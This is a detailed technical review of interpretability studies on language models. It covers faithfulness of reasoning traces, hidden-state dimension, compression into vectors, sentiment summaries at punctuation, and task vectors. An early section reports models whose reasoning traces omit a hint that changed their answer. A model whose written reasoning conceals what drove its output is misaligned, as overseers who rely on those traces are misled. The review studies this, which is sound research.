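More seriously, the shorter prompt has no reasoning tokens to patch from. The researchers instead copied hidden states from the same numbered positions in that prompt, which fall on the words "Final answer", on the answer itself, or beyond the end of the text. The control is also flawed, because patching the question tokens changes nothing. The question comes first in both prompts and its tokens can draw only on earlier text, so their hidden states are the same in both runs. Comparing reasoning tokens with matched controls is sensible, but these figures are poor evidence about whether the models rely on their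 own reasoning.

### Traces that carry a hint without naming it

Researchers often test reasoning traces by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its trace doesn't mention the professor, they call the trace unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this result with three small models, whose traces failed the test in at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched. But they object to calling such traces unfaithful, because they regard a trace as a lossy compression of the model's computation, which may leave out the hint and still describe other influences on the answer.

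To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But sampling more traces always raises this chance. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 89%. For two less conspicuous hints, the chance hardly rose with more traces in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava see this contrast as support for their view, though it could simply mean that models almost never mention those hints.

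Their mediation analysis, which measures changes in the probability of the hinted answer, is more informative. They measured the natural direct effect by adding the hint to the question but keeping the trace the model had written without it. They measured the natural indirect effect by leaving the hint out of the question and supplying a trace the model had written when the hint was present. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint.

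The relative size of the direct and indirect effects depended on the hint. The direct effect was usually larger when the answer appeared in a line of metadata. The indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the correct options in the examples and the suggested option in the question. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the traces written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

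The answer line also complicates this analysis. A model that switches to B because of a hint may well end its trace with "so the answer is B". When it reads that trace after the question without the hint, it may copy the answer, as small models often did in Garcia's experiments. The hint would then have acted through the written text, but perhaps only through that one sentence. Removing any stated answer from both traces before measuring the indirect effect would show how much the rest of the reasoning contributes.

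The separation of silent traces from the others is also imperfect, because the language model that judged whether a trace acknowledged the hint found only 31% of the acknowledgements that human annotators found. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the results changed little.

Their examples show how a hint can influence the answer without appearing in the trace. In one hinted trace, the model treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstructions, which made the hinted answer seem reasonable. A reader could find the bad step, and correcting it might well change the answer. But the reader could not tell from the text that the model had taken that step because of the hint.

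## How compact hidden states are, and how compact they can be made

Since a reasoning trace can leave out a hint that influenced the answer, researchers also look for summaries in a model's hidden states. They often report that these states are low-dimensional. This can mean three things, and whether it is evidence of a summary depends on which one is meant. The information about a 400-token review may be stored at only two or three tokens. The states may vary along only a few directions. Or they may lie on a curved surface where a few coordinates specify any point, which means that their intrinsic dimension is low.

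A shape can extend in more directions than its intrinsic dimension. A coiled spring extends in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the wire, gives any position on it. The number of tokens is a separate measure. The hidden state at a single full stop occupies one token but has 4,096 coordinates in many models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

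A single hidden state is a point, so researchers measure the dimension of a set of states, usually from thousands of texts. Many estimators rely on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. When d is large, even a tiny increase in distance takes in many more points, so a state's second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest.

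The TwoNN estimator uses this fact. For each state, the researcher divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest, which gives a ratio μ. If the states are spread evenly over such short distances, the chance that μ exceeds a value x is x^(−d). The best estimate of d from N states is then

d̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ

Suppose five states have ratios of 1.05, 1.02, 1.20, 1.08 and 1.15. Their natural logarithms add up to 0.468, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.468, or about 10.7. The median ratio would be 2 for states on a line and about 1.07 for states in ten dimensions. Real estimates need far more than five states.

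In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied a generalised version of this method to five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 fragments of 20 words from each of three collections of text and recorded the hidden state at the last token, because only that state can draw on the whole fragment. Noise can distort the shortest distances, so they compared more distant neighbours, typically the 32nd and the 64th.

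The states had 4,096 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension was only on the order of 10. It peaked in the middle layers. In most of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was largely over by layer 20. The dimension stayed low across the layers on shuffled text, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak seems to depend on learned processing of meaningful text.

Around the peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or detecting particular words in it, while their accuracy on grammar and meaning reached or came close to its maximum. This would be expected if the model were replacing surface detail with a more abstract description. But the dimension was rising at the time, so an abstract description can evidently vary in more ways than a surface one. The fragments were short, but Cheng and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 128-token texts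 and got very similar results.

### Lower dimension in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, report the opposite pattern, in which the intrinsic dimension of hidden states fell in the middle layers. They recorded the hidden state at the newest token at each step as a model wrote solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems.

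The estimators probably don't explain the disagreement, since both use nearest neighbours and, at their smallest settings, both reduce to the TwoNN formula above. The samples differ much more. Cheng and colleagues took one state from each fragment, while Zhang and colleagues took many from each solution. Two successive steps of a solution share nearly all their context, so a state's nearest neighbour may simply be the state from the step before. Solutions to school mathematics problems are also less varied than novels and web pages. These differences make the two sets of figures hard to compare, but they don't by themselves explain why the dimension falls specifically in the middle layers.

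In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the model word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained probes on the change that each layer makes to the hidden state. Probes trained on one set of words recognised the rules in the other set best in the middle layers, where the words were harder to recover. The researchers conclude that these layers turn words into compact representations of rules. However, they measured dimension on the mathematics solutions, not on the word patterns, so they did not show that the states in which they found the rules are low-dimensional.

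The choice of token also matters, as Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found with a measure called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, then

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. Haim and McNamee ran three models on sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop. At the full stops, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and was then stable. At the fourth token from the end, which differed from passage to passage, the ratio's profile across layers was broader and often had several peaks.

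### How one large state produces a compression valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the tokens within one text instead of comparing different texts. They treated the hidden states as arrows and calculated pⱼ, the share of their total squared length that lies along direction j. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Low entropy means that a few directions dominate. In Pythia, a family of models that process text from left to right, entropy dropped in the middle layers and then recovered. This dip, called a compression valley, was deeper in larger versions of Pythia and largely absent in BERT, an older model in which each token can draw on text on both sides. Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as an information bottleneck, in which the model filters out detail and keeps what matters. In support, they found that states from intermediate layers usually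 worked better than those from the last layer across 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a simpler cause of this compactness. In the middle layers, the hidden state at the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, grows enormously, often to a thousand or more times its earlier length. They prove that a single direction must then account for at least c/(c + 1) of the hidden states' total squared length, where c is the squared length of the first token's state divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others.

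For example, if a text has 101 tokens whose states all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the entropy is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If the first state becomes 1,000 times longer, the share of its direction rises to 99.99% and the entropy falls to about 0.002 bits, even though the other 100 states have not changed.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed this cause in Llama 3 8B by removing one first-layer component's contribution to the first token's state. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Other models build up the large state in several stages, and the valley disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them.

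This makes the valley poor evidence of a summary. The first token can't draw on later ones, so the state that causes the valley contains no information about the rest of the input. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still suggest that a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context, but their results better support their claim that tokens exchange less information in these layers. Many attention heads there attend mainly to the first token (an "attention sink"), which adds almost nothing to the other tokens' states.

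Low entropy and usefulness are also less closely related than the bottleneck account suggests. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that classifiers worked best on states from 25 to 75% of a model's depth, but that the model's own predictions kept improving up to the last layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the states with the lowest entropy are not the most useful for comparing texts. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B falls sharply after the first layer and then rises to a peak around layer 27 of 32, so the low-entropy layers need not be in the middle.

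### Variety across inputs and detail about one input

The findings conflict less than they first appear to, because they describe different sets of states.

| States in the sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of many unrelated fragments | Nearest neighbours | Peak in the middle layers |
| Newest token at each step of mathematics solutions | Nearest neighbours | Drop in the middle layers |
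| Final full stop of many passages | Participation ratio | Early rise and fall, then stable |
| Fourth token from the end of many passages | Participation ratio | Broad, often with several peaks |
| All the tokens of one text | Entropy | Drop in the middle layers of Pythia |

None of these measures shows how much detail a model keeps about one input. Suppose a researcher estimates the dimension of the hidden states from 10,000 reviews of the same restaurant, then replaces most of the reviews with poems and contracts. The estimate will probably change, but the hidden state for each remaining review, and the information in it, will stay the same.

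A low dimension doesn't limit the amount of information the states can hold. In principle, a single number with enough decimal places could encode a whole review, and the states for all possible reviews would then lie on a line. Conversely, the states may vary in 50 independent ways, none of which is relevant to whether the customer would return.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring retained information. It converts hidden states from Llama 3.2 1B into binary codes and estimates the entropy of the codes over 262,144 samples of text. At each layer, the entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, which takes more tokens in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which the model discards or distorts information. If so, one state can't keep every detail of a long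 text. But the limit may come partly from the binary code, and details missing from one token's state may still be available in the states of earlier tokens. Trying to recover the text from a state would test more directly how much it can hold.

### Training models to compress

Researchers can also train a model to compress its input. Gist tokens, which Jesse Mu and colleagues introduced in 2023, are extra tokens placed between an instruction and the text after it. The gist tokens can attend to the instruction, but an attention mask prevents all later tokens from doing so. The instruction can therefore affect the response only through the hidden states of the gist tokens. Training the model to respond correctly under this mask teaches it to store what it needs from the instruction in those states. A user can then save the states and reuse them without the instruction.

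A single gist token has a hidden state at every layer, so in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, it consists of 131,072 numbers.

AutoCompressors, also from 2023, apply the idea to long documents. The model reads a document in segments and produces a few summary vectors for each one, which act as extra input tokens when it reads later segments. Newer methods follow the same general approach, as *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) describes. The In-Context Autoencoder (2024) uses an adapted copy of the model to compress a text into a quarter as many memory slots as it has tokens. Activation Beacon (2025) works through inputs of up to 400,000 tokens in chunks, compressing the data that the attention operation stores at every layer. All these methods aim to preserve what later tasks require, which need not include the exact words.

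### Recovering 1,568 tokens from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, set out to recover the exact words. They left the model's weights unchanged, placed a trainable vector e where the first input token would go, and adjusted its numbers to make the text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is

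L(e) = −Σ log P(xᵢ | e, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Llama 3.1 8B recovered up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly from one vector. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens.

Fitting 1,568 tokens into one vector is a compression of about 1,500 to 1 in tokens, but there may be no compression at all in bits. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes 17 bits and specifying 1,568 takes about 27,000. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. The model can also predict much of an ordinary text without the vector, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Tarasov and colleagues estimate that it supplies about 4,400 bits for an average of 1,438 tokens, or roughly 3 bits per token.

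They also found a weakness in how the original study measured success. The usual test, teacher forcing, gives the model the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one. On texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.96% of the time with teacher forcing, but its accuracy averaged 40% when it had to continue from its own output, with a standard deviation of 49 points. A spread this large means the model reproduced most texts either almost completely or hardly at all. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, and an error there throws off everything after it.

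To avoid this problem, Tarasov and colleagues added tokens to the target text one at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. By this stricter standard, one vector still held 1,438 tokens on average, although the number varied widely between texts. This result largely supports the original claim about capacity.

Capacity also depends on the model that reads the vector. When the researchers kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, one vector held 119 tokens. With eight layers it held 625, and with all 36 it held 774. They describe the increase with depth as consistent across models, but with SmolLM2, a smaller model, one vector held 455 tokens with eight layers and 335 with the full model.

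### Recovering a text is different from using it

Adding a vector that contains a whole text can make a model worse at answering questions about that text. Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector in front of the original text and gave Llama 3.1 8B two multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would give 25%. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on a set of easy science questions. The text was still in the prompt, so the vector must have interfered with the model's use of it. On a third test, in which the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, whereas a random vector did little harm.

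The researchers then blocked attention to the vector at different layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text, so the vector supplies the words and lowers accuracy in the same early layers. Attention to the vector was highest in the late layers, but blocking it in any one of them had little effect on either task, so the amount of attention was a poor guide to the vector's influence.

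The same experiments show that a low-dimensional description can be misleading. As the target text grew, the vector followed a path, and about 83 directions accounted for 99% of the variance along it. But when the researchers rebuilt the vectors from their main directions, they needed substantially more than 83 to recover the text almost perfectly, so directions with very little variance can contain essential detail. The low dimension also described only the path, since different training settings produced equally good vectors for the same text that were almost perpendicular to one another.

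### Capacity and habit

A forced bottleneck shows that a model can store and use information in a small space under those conditions. With gist tokens, correct responses must depend on the gist states, but training changed the model to make this possible. The single-vector method leaves the model unchanged but uses an outside procedure to search for a vector that the model might never produce by itself.

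In an ordinary model, every token can attend to all earlier tokens at every layer, so the model has much less need to gather information in one place. A model that is forced to rely on a compact summary can learn to write good ones, but this doesn't show that ordinary models summarize their inputs.

A researcher could test whether an ordinary model already compresses text into a few tokens by applying a gist-style mask without retraining the model. From some middle layer onwards, the mask would let later tokens attend only to a few candidate summary tokens. If the answers hardly changed, the model must already have moved what it needed out of the rest of the text by that layer. Worse answers would be harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar mask can itself disrupt the model.

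Haim and McNamee ran a related experiment on ordinary models, with prompts such as "Four months from March is". At a chosen layer, they shifted the hidden state at "March" towards the average state for another month, and measured how far the model's output moved towards the new correct answer. This worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, shifting the state at the final token towards a different answer worked instead. The models had apparently finished using the state at "March" by that depth.

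Any such model has to make some transfer like this, because the next token depends only on the final token's state at the last layer. The result is informative because the transfer happens so early. But the prompts were a few words long and the answer was one of 12 months, so the final token may have held only the answer, with no summary of the input.

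## Sentiment stored at commas and full stops

The final token may hold only the model's answer, so a summary is easier to recognise at a token in the middle of a text. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-2 and Pythia models store the sentiment of a phrase at the comma or full stop after it, even though punctuation has no sentiment of its own. They called this the summarization motif. Their study was an early one to change a hidden summary and measure the effect on the answer, instead of only decoding the summary.

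### Finding a sentiment direction and removing it

The researchers began with short artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." The model then had to continue the words "Conclusion: This movie is". Other reviews had a negative adjective and verb. One way to find a sentiment direction is to record the hidden state at each adjective, at a chosen layer, and take the difference of the means:

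w = mean state at positive adjectives − mean state at negative adjectives

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels out whatever the two groups share, such as every word being an adjective in the same place. Suppose hidden states had only three coordinates, with a mean of (3, 1, 2) for positive adjectives and (−1, 1, 0) for negative ones. Then w, the difference between the means, is (4, 0, 2), and h·w gives a sentiment score for any token with state h.

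Directional ablation sets this score to zero and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If h is (3, 7, 4) and w is (4, 0, 2), then h·w is 20. The squared length of w is also 20, so the researcher subtracts w once and gets (−1, 7, 2), which has a score of zero. The second coordinate, which might encode something about grammar, is still 7. After the researcher repeats the ablation on every token, positive and negative words no longer differ along w.

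The score reflects context as well as single words. When GPT-2 processes "You never fail", the score at "fail" is negative in the first layers and turns positive a few layers later.

Tigges and colleagues compared five ways of finding the sentiment direction. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that swapping the value along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2, the DAS direction and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means two directions are identical. But in Pythia-1.4B, swapping values between positive and negative phrases from film reviews reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases along the DAS direction, 17.4% along the difference of means and 0.6% along a random direction. Some of DAS's lead may be misleading, since a direction trained to change the answer may do so by a route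 the model doesn't normally use.

### Two people and a party

To study summaries at punctuation, Tigges and colleagues wrote stories about two people with different tastes. One might begin "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", followed by a similar sentence in which Mark loves parties. Both are then invited to a gala, and the story breaks off at "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this.

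The researchers measured the preference with the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so

logit(nervous) − logit(excited) = ln [P(nervous) / P(excited)]

A difference of 2 means that "nervous" is about 7.4 times as probable as "excited".

Some attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words before it. They tended to copy information from the comma to the second "John" and to "feels", and later heads used those two tokens to predict the final word. Information about John's attitude could therefore pass from "hates" to the comma, then to his name, and then to the answer.

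To measure how much depended on the comma, the researchers changed what the attention heads could read there. A head first gives each earlier token a weight aᵢ. It then adds up the tokens' value vectors vᵢ, which it calculates from their hidden states:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Tigges and colleagues replaced value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences, but kept the attention weights from the original run. Otherwise, the model could have stopped attending to the altered comma and relied on other tokens, which would have hidden the comma's normal contribution. However, freezing the attention weights excludes any effect the comma has on where later tokens attend, and it can't show how well the model would perform if its attention could shift to other tokens.

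| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The phrase, with the comma kept as it was | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

In Pearl's terms, the second row is roughly the direct effect and the third row is roughly the indirect effect, so about half of the phrase's influence passed through the comma. The two effects add up to the total, which is less surprising because fixed weights remove one of the main ways the two routes could interact.

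The patch replaced the comma values with values from a story with the opposite preferences, and the model's answer moved in the direction those preferences predict. This shows that the comma values influence which answer the model gives, as well as being necessary for it.

The comma's share can vary within the same model. In another version, each preference was a complete sentence, such as "John loves parties", followed by irrelevant remarks about a red hat or a walk around the lake. The researchers divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

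| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may matter more as models handle longer texts. That is plausible, but 22 tokens is roughly one sentence. The ratio of the two effects would also rise if the full stops' effect stayed the same and the phrases' effect shrank. Nor does the ratio show how large the effects are, since 0.6/0.6 and 0.2/0.2 both equal 1, although the patches hardly matter in the second case.

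### Removing sentiment from film reviews

Sentiment in these stories depends on a few verbs in fixed places. For more natural text, the researchers used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether Pythia-2.8B gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. They kept only the reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

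They removed the DAS direction at every layer, first from all tokens and then only from the commas. In a separate test, they replaced the entire hidden state at each comma with the average comma state.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, at all tokens | over 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction, at all tokens | 62% | 71% |
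| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole comma state, replaced by the average | 81% | 17% |

The abstract of the paper reports the main results as 76% and 36% of above-chance accuracy. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the model starts 50 points above chance:

All tokens: (100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 38/50 = 76%

Commas only: (100 − 82) / (100 − 50) = 18/50 = 36%

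Removing sentiment only at the commas causes 47% (18/38) of the accuracy loss caused by removing it everywhere, which is why the paper calls it nearly half. The second figure, 36%, is not a share of the first. Measured by logit difference, the share is about 25% (18/71). Accuracy changes only when the verdict on a review flips, while the logit difference also changes when a verdict becomes less certain.

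Replacing everything at the commas (last row of the table) did hardly more harm than removing one direction, so nearly all that the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction. That makes the summary very compact, with one number per comma at each layer. Replacing everything also doesn't depend on DAS, so doubts about learned directions don't undermine the finding that the commas matter.

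Tigges and colleagues describe the commas as a partial information bottleneck. The model still classified 82% of the reviews correctly without the sentiment at the commas, so much of the sentiment must reach the answer by other routes. They identified one such route in GPT-2. On the artificial reviews, attention heads at the final token took sentiment from the second "movie", which acted as a summary, but also directly from the adjective and the verb. For the film reviews, a useful further test would remove the sentiment direction everywhere except at the commas, to show how accurately the model can classify reviews from the commas alone. That accuracy need not match the 18 points lost in the first test, because several tokens may carry the same sentiment.

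The choice of reviews also limits the claim. The model had already classified all of them correctly, so accuracy could only fall, and the results don't cover reviews that it got wrong. It may have got some of those wrong because its summary at a comma was poor, or it may have formed no summary. Removing random directions shows that a small disturbance alone doesn't spoil many correct answers. But hidden states probably vary much less along a random direction than along one for sentiment, so a stricter control would be to remove a direction along which they vary a lot but which is unrelated to sentiment, such as one for tense.

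Chance accuracy may not be exactly 50% either. If ablation made the model answer "positive" for every review, its accuracy would equal the share of selected reviews that are positive.

These figures also do not show that commas are special. Sentiment may spread to every token after an emotional word. If so, removing it from an equal number of words such as "the" would do similar harm.

### Other information at punctuation

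Later studies found that punctuation and function words hold more than sentiment. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) took one token's hidden states from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. They measured the error as −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ), where eᵢ is a vector made from the states at token i. On Wikipedia text, determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation gave the lowest errors, while nouns gave some of the highest. The pattern held across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

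This shows that earlier text can be decoded from these tokens. To test whether answers depend on them, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the prompt. One of their tests, BABILong, scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Without punctuation, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 38.8% to 35.9%, and Mistral 7B's from 37.3% to 32.2%. But deleting a full stop also removes the boundary between facts, so accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was less clear, not because stored information was lost. Removing the articles "a", "an" and "the" left Llama 3 8B at 38.9%, so the model evidently didn't need them to answer, even though determiners had been among the best tokens for reconstructing earlier text.

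In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) left the prompt intact but restricted which tokens the model could attend to. They noticed that separators, such as commas, full stops and line breaks, receive a large share of attention, and inferred that each one contains a compressed version of the segment before it. High attention is weak evidence for this, because the first token is also an attention sink and has no earlier text to compress. Their masking experiment is better evidence. Without retraining Llama 3 8B, they let each token attend only to the first three tokens, all earlier separators and the nearest 256 tokens. The table compares this mask with ones that also hide distant separators.

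| Tokens left visible | Stored attention data used, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Stored attention data used, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% | 100% | 65.7% |
| First 3, separators and nearest 256 | 47% | 77.2% | 45% | 64.7% |
| First 3 and nearest 380 | 48% | 70.9% | 53% | 63.4% |
| First 3 and nearest 256 | 26% | 69.7% | 38% | 62.1% |

This is close to putting a gist-style mask on an ordinary model, and the model lost less than one point on GSM8K. With about the same amount of stored data, the model scored six points higher when it kept separators than when it kept more of the recent text. Chen and colleagues report that keeping tokens at fixed intervals instead of separators did significantly worse. The benefit therefore depends on which distant tokens remain visible, not just how many.

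However, the model could still attend directly to the nearest 256 tokens, and a grade-school problem with its solution usually fits within that window. The GSM8K prompt puts eight worked examples before the problem, so the model probably needed the separators only for information about the examples, and it may need little more from those than the style of solution. Chen and colleagues also trained models with this mask from the start, but those results, like results from models trained with gist tokens, show only what a model can learn to do.

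### Models that store information without using it

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on punctuation to solve logic puzzles. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown to questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the hidden states at the full stops and the question mark to zero to test whether those states were necessary. They then kept only those states and set all the others to zero to test whether they were sufficient. The punctuation states were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

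Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was enough by itself in the last five layers. But the question mark ends the puzzle, so the model would have to gather what it needs for its answer there anyway. The full stops are a better test of intermediate summaries, but their results are harder to interpret. At layer 4, GPT-2 did badly when the researchers zeroed only the full stops, yet it did well when only the question mark remained, so it could answer without the full stops. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Some of the failures may also have occurred because setting states to zero disrupts the model.

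They also swapped the state at a single full stop between two puzzles. If one began "Dave is nice" and the other "Ben is purple", they moved the full stop's state from the second puzzle into the first and asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek gave the answer implied by the second puzzle about 20% of the time at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. Swapping the words of the sentence instead lost much of its effect at the same layer, which is consistent with the information having just moved to the full stop. The effect of swapping the full stop also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had almost no effect on Gemma. The researchers suggest that the size of the context window may explain the difference. However, GPT-2 has the smallest window and Gemma the largest, so the effect was weaker with the larger window, the opposite of what Tigges and colleagues expected for longer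 contexts. A comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't settle the matter.

Experiments on poetry most clearly separate the information a model stores from the information it uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, similar probes did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies. The signal at the line break was clear in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and it generally grew with model size.

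Ma and Rui then patched in the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48–78%). Patching the last word of the line worked well in early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30, as the effect of patching the line break rose. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. These models still relied on the rhyming word itself, even though a probe could read the rhyme from the line break.

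The transfer in Gemma seems to depend on very few components. Patching the three attention heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter test, which passed only changes at the last word through those heads, produced it in 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state.

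These rates come from only five pairs of couplets, with 20 completions for each, and at layer 33 they ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The line break also has to store only one rhyme, determined by a single word, while a comma in a film review may have to combine the sentiment of several words. A model could therefore use one kind of stored information without using the other.

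## Lists of examples condensed into a task vector

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can continue with "Yellow". The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to infer it from the two complete pairs. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. The rule comes from the list as a whole, whereas the sentiment at a comma comes from one phrase and the rhyme at a line break comes from one word.

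### One hidden state in place of the list

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argue that a model compresses the list into a single hidden state, which they call a task vector. Let S be the list of examples, x the new word (the query) and T the model. In principle, T could use S in any way, for instance by finding the example most similar to the query. The researchers propose that it works in two steps:

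T([S, x]) ≈ f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

The early layers (A) turn the list into a vector θ that doesn't depend on the query. The later layers (f) then apply θ to the query without using the list again. Neither part is guaranteed, because every layer can attend to both the list and the query. The following procedure enforces the separation:

1. Put a dummy query after the list, such as "Plum →", and run the model.
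2. Store the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Start a new run that contains only the real query, "Corn →".
4. Replace the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

The researchers tried different values of L and got the best results in the middle layers. This makes sense because the state at the arrow probably contains little information about the rule in early layers, and in late layers it may already contain the colour of a plum.

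The experiments covered seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with one-token answers. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 13B, a model from 2023. These figures are out of date and are useful mainly for comparing the three conditions.

| Task | Example | No examples | Task vector | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | a,b,c → a | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last item | a,b,c → c | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
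| Next letter | a → b | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous letter | b → a | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Past tense | go → went | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonym | happy → sad | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Capital city | France → Paris | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| French to English | bonjour → hello | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Across the seven models, accuracy with the vector was about 80–90% of accuracy with the full list. This comparison slightly overstates the vector's effect, because the models got some answers right without any examples. On French to English, the vector gave 75% of the full list's accuracy but only 62% of the list's improvement over using no examples. The vector worked much less well in the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, on English to Spanish, where accuracy was 0.10 with no examples, 0.26 with the vector and 0.76 with the list.

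This insertion test shows that the vector is largely sufficient for many of these tasks. But like the summary-only test, it removes the original input, so it can't show whether the model relies on the vector when the list is present.

Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the list still in the prompt, giving the model examples of one task and inserting the vector for another. With examples of the next letter and a vector for capital letters, the model capitalised the letter in 77% of cases. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form in 95%. This is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only the hidden summary, and the answer changed to match it.

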